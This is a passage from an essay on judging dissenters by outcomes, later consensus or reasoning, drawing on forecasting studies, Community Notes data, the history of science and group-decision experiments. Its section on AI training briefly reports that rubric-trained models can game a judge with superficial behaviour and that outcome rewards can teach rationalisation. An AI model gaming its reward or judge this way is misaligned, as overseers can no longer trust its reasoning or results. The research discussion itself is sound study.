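Under reciprocal scoring, people can lose money by using private knowledge. Suppose the other team gives an event a 10% chance, and a forecaster who has read an obscure, untranslated article gives it 60%. She thinks the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article and coming to agree with her. On average, she expects their median to be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. Forecasting 15% also maximises her expected prize, so she has a reason to keep most of her dissent to herself.

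Karger and colleagues reply that the teams should be large and share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should then announce almost exactly 60%.

This answer depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding the article, the whole team misses it about 60% of the time, and her best forecast falls to about 30%. Many dissenters also have no secret evidence but interpret the same facts differently from everyone else. The team members' chances of coming to agree with them then aren't independent, because whatever leads one member to reject the dissenter's interpretation will probably lead the others to reject it too.

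The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring avoids this difficulty by assuming that forecasters consider every answer equally likely before doing any research. Where a consensus already exists, forecasters expect the other team to lean towards it and can earn more by leaning the same way. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though by only about 15% on average.

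Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, deal with part of the problem by letting the judge see the dissent first. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. The organisers pay everyone else according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, using the final forecast as the standard. If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q₁ and the final one is r, the payment is proportional to:

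r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 60% gains 0.75 if the final forecast is 60%, loses 0.55 if it has fallen back to 10%, and scores zero if it ends at about 31%. People who copy the previous forecast score zero.

The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because they have seen everyone else's forecasts and have some evidence of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Enough people must come between a forecaster and the final judge that the forecaster can't mislead the judge. Everyone's evidence must be independent once the true answer is fixed. The forecasters must also share the same starting assumptions, so that each treats a surprising forecast as a sign that its author knows something. Real dissenters often can't count on this, because their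 colleagues may dismiss them as cranks.

### Reputation on Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, already scores people against a later consensus. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The site displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. New contributors start with a score of zero and can't write notes until they reach five, as Twitter explained when it introduced the rule. According to company guidance quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a verdict and the rating matches the later verdict, and falls when the rating is the opposite of the verdict.

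Another score determines whose ratings carry the most influence. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula:

(s − 10h) / t

In this formula, t is the number of a person's early ratings on notes that later got a verdict, and s is the number that matched it. The penalty h is the number of times they approved a note that other raters clearly considered abusive. A second round of scoring includes ratings only from people who score at least 0.66. Someone with 21 matches out of 30 scores 0.70 and qualifies, but 18 matches would give only 0.60. Ratings count as early only if they come within 48 hours and before the verdict, which stops people from building a reputation by copying known results.

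Raters who best predict agreement have more say in what the site treats as agreement. A rater who correctly defends a note that most others reject loses standing. Requiring support from people who usually disagree makes it harder for one faction to take over, but it doesn't help when both sides make the same mistake.

Most notes never get a verdict. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. About 79% were still waiting for more ratings, and about 14% had a verdict. Some of the waiting notes had too few raters. Others had plenty of ratings, in some cases mostly favourable, but the support came from only one side of politics. Verdicts that did arrive came quickly, after a median of about six hours. Raters therefore earn their reputations on the minority of notes where agreement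 was possible, and someone who dissents on a divisive subject may never get a score.

The verdicts are unstable. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Once a note appeared, people who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more hostile. The hostile group supplied only about 8% of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance, but when the researchers reran X's algorithm without that group's later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had lost their helpful status. They conclude that polarisation explains more of these losses than poor quality does, although their data can't separate honest disagreement from organised attacks.

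Some attacks are certainly organised. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to vote down a correction to one of his own posts. The correction had earned its helpful status in about three hours and lost it roughly a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. A later consensus is a poor way to judge people who can recruit voters to change it.

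### What people at the time can foresee

Hanson's markets depend on people today being able to forecast what posterity will value. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested something similar with 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Government historians later chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers used 22 labels, such as a cable's level of secrecy and whether it was meant for the secretary of state, to estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time. They also trained a model to predict the historians' choices from the text and labels of the 1973–1978 cables, then tested both methods on the 1979 cables.

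The historians had chosen 168 of the roughly 320,000 cables from that year. At the best cutoff, the contemporary labels picked out 770 cables, only 17 of which the historians had chosen. The trained model picked out 200 and got 27 right. Both methods missed more than 80% of the historians' choices, though 17 out of 770 is still about 40 times better than picking at random. The model may also have done better than its score reflects, since 83 of its 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly identified.

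The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that such predictions must fail. In his view, even an observer who knew everything that had happened so far couldn't know how significant those events were, because that depends on what happens next. One of the cables the model rated lowest was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and labeled administrative, but scholars can now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

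Danto's argument supports waiting for later judges, who know things nobody could have known at the time. It is less encouraging for an author who wants a reliable forecast of the verdict now. A market could still be useful if it identified papers with a 2% chance of mattering when the average was 0.05%, but most of those papers wouldn't matter. The study also measured importance, which isn't the same as being right. A cable can be historic because its author was badly mistaken. Risi and colleagues leave open how far scholars would agree on which records are historic, a question Hanson's pilot was meant to answer.

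### Evidence or a longer-lived fashion

A later majority can be wrong, and time doesn't always make it more impartial. A reader of *Shoulda-Listened Futures* asked whether an American loyalist, who argued in the late 1700s against leaving Britain, would get a fairer hearing today than at the time. The reader suspected it would be less fair, because later generations admire the people who won. Someone replied in the comments that some biases fade even if others persist, so neglected authors still have a better chance with later generations than with their contemporaries.

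Each of them is probably right about some cases. A scientist whose rivals disliked her can expect later judges not to share that dislike, but many of the people who judge the loyalist are citizens of the country whose independence he opposed. Whether independence was right is also partly a question of values. And historians who know how the war ended may overestimate how predictable the result was, a tendency called hindsight bias.

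How strongly later agreement supports a dissenter depends on how many times more likely that agreement is if the dissenter was right than if the dissenter was wrong. If a later majority would side with a correct dissenter 60% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds that the dissenter was right by six. But if the dissenter's students came to run the journals and had a 60% chance of prevailing whether or not the dissenter was right, their agreement is not evidence.

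Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. If the errors of n judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their judgments is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, which could easily arise if they all learned from the same textbooks, 100 historians are about as reliable as three independent ones.

Experts' agreement counts for most when they changed their minds because of new evidence that could have gone the other way. The archives that overturned the story about Britain's war debts, for example, might have confirmed it. Agreement also counts for more when it includes people who had publicly argued for the other side, since they had something to lose by changing their minds. It counts for much less if the evidence stayed the same while opponents retired and their successors learned the winning view.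 Agreement among Hanson's independent groups of historians would be stronger evidence if the groups came from different countries and schools of thought, because groups with the same training might agree even when they were wrong.

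## The case for judging the reasoning and not the result

Waiting for better-informed judges can take longer than a dissenter's life. Process scoring avoids the wait, because the evidence and reasoning behind a claim are available on the day someone makes it. Its supporters also point out that people can be right for bad reasons and wrong for good ones:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | In the 1850s John Snow argued that cholera spread through water, when most physicians blamed foul air. He compared deaths in London homes that bought water from different companies. | In 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's cooling that it was probably about 100 million years old. Many geologists assumed it was far older, and it is about 4.5 billion years old. |
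| Bad reasoning | In 1950 the writer Immanuel Velikovsky said that Venus must be hot, because he believed that Jupiter had recently thrown it out as a comet. Venus is extremely hot. | Velikovsky also believed that Venus had nearly collided with the Earth within recorded history. |

Outcome scoring gives Velikovsky's claim about heat the same credit as Snow's claim about cholera, and it marks Kelvin down even though his calculation was careful by the standards of the time.

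### Wegener's two claims

Many dissenters reason well on some points and badly on others. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, to similar fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. To explain the movement, he suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak, and Wegener himself admitted that the theory still lacked a satisfactory explanation. He died in 1930. Most geologists accepted his idea that continents move only in the 1960s, after studies of the ocean floor showed new crust forming and spreading outwards.

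Outcome scoring would have done little for Wegener in his lifetime, and might have hurt him. He believed, from measurements of longitude, that Greenland was moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year. The real figure is about two centimetres. This was the claim a scorer could have settled soonest, and it was wrong by a factor of roughly a thousand. His more famous claim, that continents move, stayed open for half a century. By the late 1960s, both outcome scoring and a later consensus would have given him credit for that claim, but none for the forces he proposed to explain it.

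A good judge of reasoning could have scored Wegener's two claims separately much earlier, giving high marks to his fossil and rock evidence that continents drift and low marks to the forces he proposed to explain the drift. A research funder could then have paid to gather more evidence of drift without believing his explanation.

### How much vindication says about reasoning

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 dissenters reason well and are right 60% of the time, and the other 900 are right 10% of the time. Then 60 good reasoners and 90 others turn out to be right, so only 60 of the 150 vindicated dissenters (40%) reasoned well. Scoring dissenters by whether they were proven right would also reject the 40 good reasoners who were wrong.

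Vindication is still informative in this example, since it raises the chance that someone reasons well from 10% to 40%. Repeated vindication is much more informative. If everyone makes two independent claims, 36 good reasoners and 9 others get both right, so good reasoners make up 80% of that group. The case for process scoring is strongest for people who dissent only once or twice, on something important.

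Suppose 100 of 1,000 dissenters reason well, and 60% of them turn out to be right, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 150 who turn out to be right, 60 reason well, or 40%. A judge of reasoning has to be fairly good to improve on this. If the judge recognises 80% of the good reasoners and mistakenly approves 10% of the others, 80 of the 170 people approved reason well, or 47%. Counting only those who were both approved and right leaves 48 good reasoners and 9 others, which raises the share to 84%. But this assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to who turns out to be right, and a judge who already knows the result may simply approve of the winners.

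### Judges who know the result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can ignore the result when they judge a decision. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions, including the relevant probabilities, and rated the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias.

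One explanation is that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision. A second experiment, with 41 people, found some evidence of this when physicians chose surgery, but none when patients chose it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test.

Another possibility is that people suspected the physicians of having extra information. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people about gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. They rated a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won, and at −6.5 if he lost. They also thought better of someone who had refused the gamble if it would have lost.

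The bias affects whom people trust next. In a fourth experiment, 29 people predicted physicians' future competence on a 100-point scale. Good outcomes raised the predictions by 3.4 points on average, even though the researchers left out the predictions of anyone who thought outcomes should matter.

The fifth experiment involved 111 students, each of whom saw only one outcome. They read about another student who drew cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won each of them $20. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, but it was a mistake after a red card. The student who won twice had therefore made a worse decision than the one who lost twice. Even so, among students who read about two wins, 13 became more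 willing to let the other student choose for them and one became less willing. Among those who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication of the first experiment with 692 people online, again found the bias. But Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a dissenter keeps being right for reasons nobody else can follow, it may be sensible to conclude that she knows something she can't explain.

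Hindsight bias is a separate problem, because knowing a result makes it seem to have been more likely. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave people short descriptions of events, each with four possible outcomes. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read no outcome, and each of the other groups read that a different one had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. On average, the first group gave a British victory a 34% chance, and people who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In further experiments, people overestimated what they would have known without the answer and what others had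 known.

The effect hasn't always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists a success with 890 people in 2021 and two failures, one of them in 2025.

Hindsight can make a surprising event look obvious, so the person who predicted it gets too little credit and everyone else gets too much blame. Recording the consensus probability when the prediction is made prevents much of this. To also prevent outcome bias, judges should score the reasoning before anyone knows the result, or work from a record that omits it.

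### Telling people how they will be judged

People may also reason differently if they know what they will be judged on. Process accountability means having to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability means answering only for the result. Psychologists had mostly favoured process accountability, because laboratory studies suggested that pressure for results made people think less carefully and stick with failing projects.

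*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* describes an experiment in which people learned to make predictions from several uncertain clues. Holding them accountable for their process encouraged too much conformity, while holding them accountable for outcomes encouraged too much deviation. A group that scores reasoning might therefore hear fewer reckless objections, but also fewer good ones.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two systems over ten months of the IARPA forecasting tournament. They trained 1,850 people in good forecasting practice, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly assigned them to one of three systems:

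- Outcome-accountable forecasters received accuracy scores as questions resolved.
- Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half came from habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the explanations without seeing the probabilities or the authors' names.
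- Hybrid forecasters received both scores, with equal weight.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored them with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The outcome group did best, at 0.277, followed by the hybrid group at 0.297 and the process group at 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over the season. The difference between individual forecasters was much smaller, at about 0.02.

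Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of all such changes improved the reader's accuracy. So judging people on their explanations can help a group even if they forecast slightly less well themselves.

These results are a serious challenge to process scoring, but the conditions suited outcome accountability. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and received feedback about three times a month, so they could find out what worked. Someone who dissents on a question that takes 30 years to settle can't learn this way. The process score was also rather crude, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have narrowed the gap.

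In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He thinks accountability helps when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they said before. People who know what the judges believe may just agree with them, so judges who score reasoning and want honest dissent should keep their own opinions to themselves.

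### Rewarding reasoning in AI systems

AI developers face the same choice when they train models. Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, while process supervision rewards the steps that led to it. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems and found that they produced similar numbers of correct answers. But getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it. Their best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained reward models to choose among many attempted solutions. A model trained on step-by-step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers.

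A person can usually check a step in a mathematical solution, but the steps in a forecast are harder to check, so researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge scores separately. They have done so partly because outcome rewards for forecasts are slow and noisy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalises the result.

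Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained AI agents that search the web before they give a probability. Their rubric covers five areas:

- whether the agent searches for information that could change the forecast, and stops when more searching adds little;
- whether it checks its sources and avoids counting copied reports as independent evidence;
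- whether it separates facts from guesses and considers other scenarios;
- whether its evidence justifies the probability and any change to it;
- whether its notes are accurate and keep the evidence on both sides.

Another AI model scores three criteria in each area from 0 to 2, without seeing the outcome. The reward is the total divided by 30, so a total of 22 gives 0.73. If the agent commits a serious violation, such as inventing a fact, the reward is −1 regardless of its total.

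The rubric also helps assign credit within a long piece of research. With a single reward at the end, a useful search and a useless one get the same credit. Chai and colleagues let the agent divide its work into segments, one for each line of inquiry. At the end of each segment, the agent writes down its current probabilities, its evidence and its open questions, then clears the raw search results from its working memory. The judge scores each segment separately, and that score affects only what the model learns from that segment.

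Ideally, the reward for segment k would be:

reward = Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ

Here Vₖ is the agent's expected final score before the segment, and Vₖ₊₁ is its expected final score afterwards. If a search finds a court filing that raises the expected score from 0.70 to 0.75, the segment earns 0.05, even if the court then does something surprising. Chai and colleagues prove that this reward has the same average effect on learning as a reward based on the final score, usually with less noise. An imperfect rubric can keep the advantage if its errors are small enough, but Chai and colleagues don't test whether their rubric's errors are.

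*Dr.Credit* (2026) deals with a related problem in research agents, which could otherwise earn credit repeatedly for finding the same thing. It records the evidence collected for each criterion, and an AI judge gives credit only for additional support.

Chai and colleagues tested their agents on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and 126 from the prediction market Polymarket. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. The last column gives the average relative score on the Polymarket questions, with the market price as the consensus.

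| Version | Brier score, ForecastBench | Brier score, Polymarket | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 | −0.087 |
| After learning from examples of segmented research | 0.192 | 0.162 | −0.028 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | −0.026 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | −0.012 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 | 0 |

Rubric training improved both scores, though only slightly on the Polymarket questions with GRPO. Scoring each investigation as a whole instead of in segments worked less well. With PPO, it left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged at 0.197 and made the relative score worse than the original model's. The segmented models had also learned from examples first, so not all of the difference comes from how the researchers divided the credit.

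Chai and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on outcomes alone, so the study doesn't measure how much rubric training improves on outcome-only reward. Rubric training did make the model a better forecaster, but the relative scores show that even the best version did worse than the market, and the model's disagreements with the market were not profitable on average.

Chai and colleagues justify scoring the process partly with a check of 150 investigations by leading AI models, covering 30 questions. The models predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. This supports the paper's point that an outcome can't reveal bad reasoning, but it is also a problem for process scoring, because there is less reason to reward good reasoning if it doesn't make forecasts more accurate. Thirty questions may be too few to show a difference, and counting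 only right and wrong answers ignores how confident the models were.

### When the judges share the consensus

The main objection to process scoring is that the judges are the dissenter's contemporaries and probably hold the view the dissenter rejects. Wegener's critics attacked his method as well as his conclusion. The palaeontologist Edward Berry complained that Wegener had started with an idea and searched the literature selectively for support. As a judge, Berry would presumably have given Wegener's reasoning a low mark.

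A rubric can build in the same preference. One of Chai and colleagues' criteria is whether the agent based its probability on a relevant base rate, a "market/consensus reference" or an explicit breakdown of scenarios. Another favours authoritative sources. In one case, the agent had to forecast whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. It began at 4%, then raised its forecast to 94% after learning that a central character was half leprechaun and seeing that the market price implied the word was likely. It was right, and using the market price was reasonable. But an agent that always moves towards the market will rarely produce useful dissent from it.

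Defenders of process scoring can reply that a rubric needn't depend on whether the judge agrees. An agent can satisfy the criterion about probabilities by working through scenarios, without mentioning the consensus. Under its instructions, the judge may not make its own forecast and must check whether the agent's evidence supports the agent's probability. Other criteria could cover whether dissenters answered the strongest objection or said what would change their minds. By those standards, Wegener's admission that he lacked a good explanation would count in his favour.

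Developers can also test the judge for bias. They could write pairs of arguments with equally good evidence, one supporting the consensus and one opposing it, and see whether the arguments for the consensus consistently score higher.

This reply only partly succeeds, because someone still has to decide which objection is strongest and which sources are reliable, and most of what they know about the field comes from the consensus. Adding criteria may not solve the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some true measure of quality.

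### Checking the rubric against results

A hybrid system can use outcomes to test whether a rubric measures anything useful. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has a model propose its own criteria for good reasoning. The model attempts each problem several times, and a criterion counts as more informative if the attempts that satisfy it are more likely to reach the correct answer. The final reward is 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a score for the reasoning.

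BestHub's *Echo* describes a similar method for forecasting. AI models write rubrics for each subject, then revise them until the rubrics rank forecasters as closely as possible to their actual performance ranking. A developer could then apply the rubrics to questions that haven't resolved yet. Chang and colleagues did something like this with people, basing half of their process score on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons.

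Adding the two rewards together may teach a model to impress the rubric's judge without improving its answers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained on rubrics can overproduce superficial behaviour, such as repeatedly correcting themselves. Its method puts the outcome and rubric scores on a common scale, each separately, before adding them, to keep noise in the rubric from distorting the outcome score.

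The check on a rubric for judging dissent should use only cases in which someone disagreed with the consensus, and it should measure relative scores. Forecasters can score well by staying close to the crowd, so a rubric chosen because it matches ordinary accuracy could easily reward deference.

Checking a rubric can be much quicker than checking a person. A single dissenter may need 84 resolved cases to establish a convincing record, but researchers can test a rubric on cases from hundreds of people. If dissents that pass the rubric are right 60% of the time and those that fail are right 10% of the time, 20 cases of each kind would put the difference almost four standard errors above zero. If the rates are 35% and 25%, it would take about 170 of each to reach two standard errors.

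The judges must also score the old arguments without knowing who turned out to be right, which is difficult with famous cases. Any geologist today knows that Wegener was right about the continents, and the training data of any AI model trained on modern textbooks includes this information.

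## The case for valuing dissent that turns out wrong

Scoring dissent by outcomes, a later consensus or process means judging the dissenter's own claim. Dissent can also be judged by what it does for everybody else. A dissenter who is wrong may still prompt a group to look for evidence it would have missed, but a vindication label would mark that person as not valuable.

### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill made the classic version of this case in *On Liberty* (1859). Some of his reasons for tolerating unpopular opinions are that they may be true or partly true, and a vindication label could reward dissenters for that. But he also argued that an entirely false opinion is useful. This argument has three premises:

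1. People understand why an opinion is true only if they can answer the objections to it.
2. They rarely work out the answers unless somebody presses the objections.
3. Someone who believes an objection presses it better than someone who doesn't.

Mill thought that a true opinion without opponents becomes a "dead dogma" whose meaning people may eventually forget. If he was right, a sincere dissenter can help other people understand the truth by arguing against it. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. On other subjects, if an opinion had no real opponents, he wanted people to invent them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

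Mill was mainly concerned with understanding, and a group can understand its opinion better without making better decisions. Psychologists have since tested the stronger claim that mistaken dissent improves people's judgement.

### How a wrong dissenter affects other people

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor disagreed with the others but gave an answer that was even further off, participants' error rate fell to 9%.

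The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks dissent also changes how people approach a problem. When most of a group disagrees with someone, that person tends to consider only the majority's answer and their own. When only a minority disagrees, people look at the issue from more angles. Nemeth and Wachtler tested this in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence* (1983) by asking people to find a simple figure hidden in more complicated ones. Participants were more likely to copy a majority's answers, while those exposed to a minority found solutions that the minority hadn't offered, and these tended to be correct.

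In a later experiment, Nemeth and Julianne Kwan showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap", in which everyone first noticed the word "now". They told some people that a majority had first seen "won", and told others that only a minority had. Those told about a majority found more backward words but fewer of the others, so their total was no better than that of people who were told nothing. Those told about a minority searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words overall.

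In *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (1990), Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues looked for a similar effect on memory. They played 66 students three lists of words and asked which category they noticed first. The lists made "fruits" the obvious answer. Some students then learned that one person in their group of four had noticed "birds" first, and others learned that three people had. The students then heard all the words again and tried to recall them. Those who had learned of a lone dissenter on all three lists remembered 60%, compared with 48% for students who had received no feedback and 39% for those who had learned of a dissenting majority on all three lists. Hearing about the dissent only once made no significant difference.

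In a second experiment, with 91 students, a consistent dissenter raised recall from 48% to 54%. Dissenters who changed their position, or sometimes agreed with the majority, didn't significantly improve recall. The overall difference between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. Noticing birds first isn't a mistake either, so these experiments are about unusual answers more than wrong ones.

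*Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* (Martin and Hewstone, 1999) came closer to testing wrong answers. Participants read a problem with one of three solutions, only one of which was the best, and then tried to solve a similar problem. They were more likely to find the best solution to the second problem if a minority had endorsed the solution they read, whichever of the three it was. The experiment didn't support Nemeth's prediction about majorities.

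Minority dissent isn't the best influence on every task. Peterson and Nemeth (1996), in *Focus versus flexibility*, found that a majority can improve performance on tasks that require concentrating on one aspect of a problem. Wrong dissenters can also persuade people. Nemeth and colleagues describe an experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues in which two members of a group of six kept calling blue slides green. The other four called them green about 8% of the time, and most of them later classified more blue-green colours as green.

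### Solving a problem when nobody starts with the answer

The best evidence that wrong dissent improves decisions comes from Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked students to help an airline choose between four pilots. In the full set of 40 facts, the best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student received only some of the facts, in which the best candidate had three strengths and three weaknesses and the others each had four strengths and two weaknesses. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because a group can identify the best option only by pooling what each member knows.

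After learning their facts, the students privately chose a candidate. The researchers then used these choices to form three-person groups, some of which agreed and some of which didn't. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision. The results cover 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate | Average discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% | – |
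| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% | 15 minutes |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate and one preferred another | 28% | 24 minutes |
| All three preferred different wrong candidates | 25% | 27 minutes |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate and one preferred the best | 65% | 23 minutes |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates and one preferred the best | 59% | 28 minutes |

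Among groups in which nobody initially preferred the best candidate, 12 of the 46 whose members disagreed chose that candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 whose members agreed. Scoring dissent by whether it was later proven right would have given no credit to any dissenter in those 46 groups, because they all initially preferred a worse candidate. Many models of group decisions assume that a group can't choose an option that none of its members favoured beforehand, but about a quarter of the groups with disagreement did.

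Dissent still helped more when one of the dissenters was right. Wrong dissent raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, and having someone who favoured the best candidate raised it by another 36. The first effect is also much less certain, since it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044).

Disagreement helped because it made groups talk about more of what they knew. Groups that started in agreement mentioned 54% of the facts, while those with dissent mentioned 71%. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts and chose its favourite. Dissenters who preferred the wrong candidate still got their groups to discuss the best one more. Once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accounted for the amount of discussion about the best candidate, disagreement no longer predicted success.

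Other experiments have had mixed results. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus, who developed the hidden profile task, found that groups solved it 12% of the time with conflicting information and 24% without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, and that at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions. *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, an earlier study by the same team as the pilot experiment, found success rates of 50% when all three members disagreed, 5% with a single dissenter and zero without dissent. But there were only three candidates, so every group whose members all disagreed included someone who was right.

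Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used a similar task with 30 groups, some of which were first trained to avoid common mistakes. Dissent had no significant overall effect on decision quality. It seemed to help groups without training, but the evidence was weak. With about five groups in each condition, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Dissenters in this study also talked more about facts that supported their own candidates. Klocke suggests that people who feel strongly may choose evidence to win the argument, whereas the students in the pilot experiment probably had only slight preferences.

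### Genuine and contrived dissent

If dissent helps even when it is wrong, a group could appoint someone to disagree. Mill's third premise implies that an appointed dissenter would help less than a real opponent, and several experiments support him.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into three-person groups. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's preference whatever they believe. They then measured how much each group sought information that favoured its preferred option. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and changes in the groups' confidence helped to explain the effect. The experiment studied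 how groups search for information, and less biased searching doesn't always lead to a better decision.

People may respond differently to the same arguments if they know the speaker is acting. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment about compensation for an injured person. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups another member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original opinion. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers then tried a devil's advocate known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and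 one whose opinion was unknown. Genuine dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three.

Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending (interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*). She thinks a more serious exercise can come close to real dissent. One investment firm, for example, has staff spend several days writing a case against each investment it has decided to make, and then answer questions about the case.

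Contrived dissent can still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. Contrived dissent may also help when a group already has real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups with both genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist.

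Software can also voice dissent. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups. When an AI system argued against the majority, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. When it passed on messages from members of the minority, the minority members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Groups may therefore find it easier to hear objections from an AI system than to protect the people who hold them.

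### Dissent in real organisations

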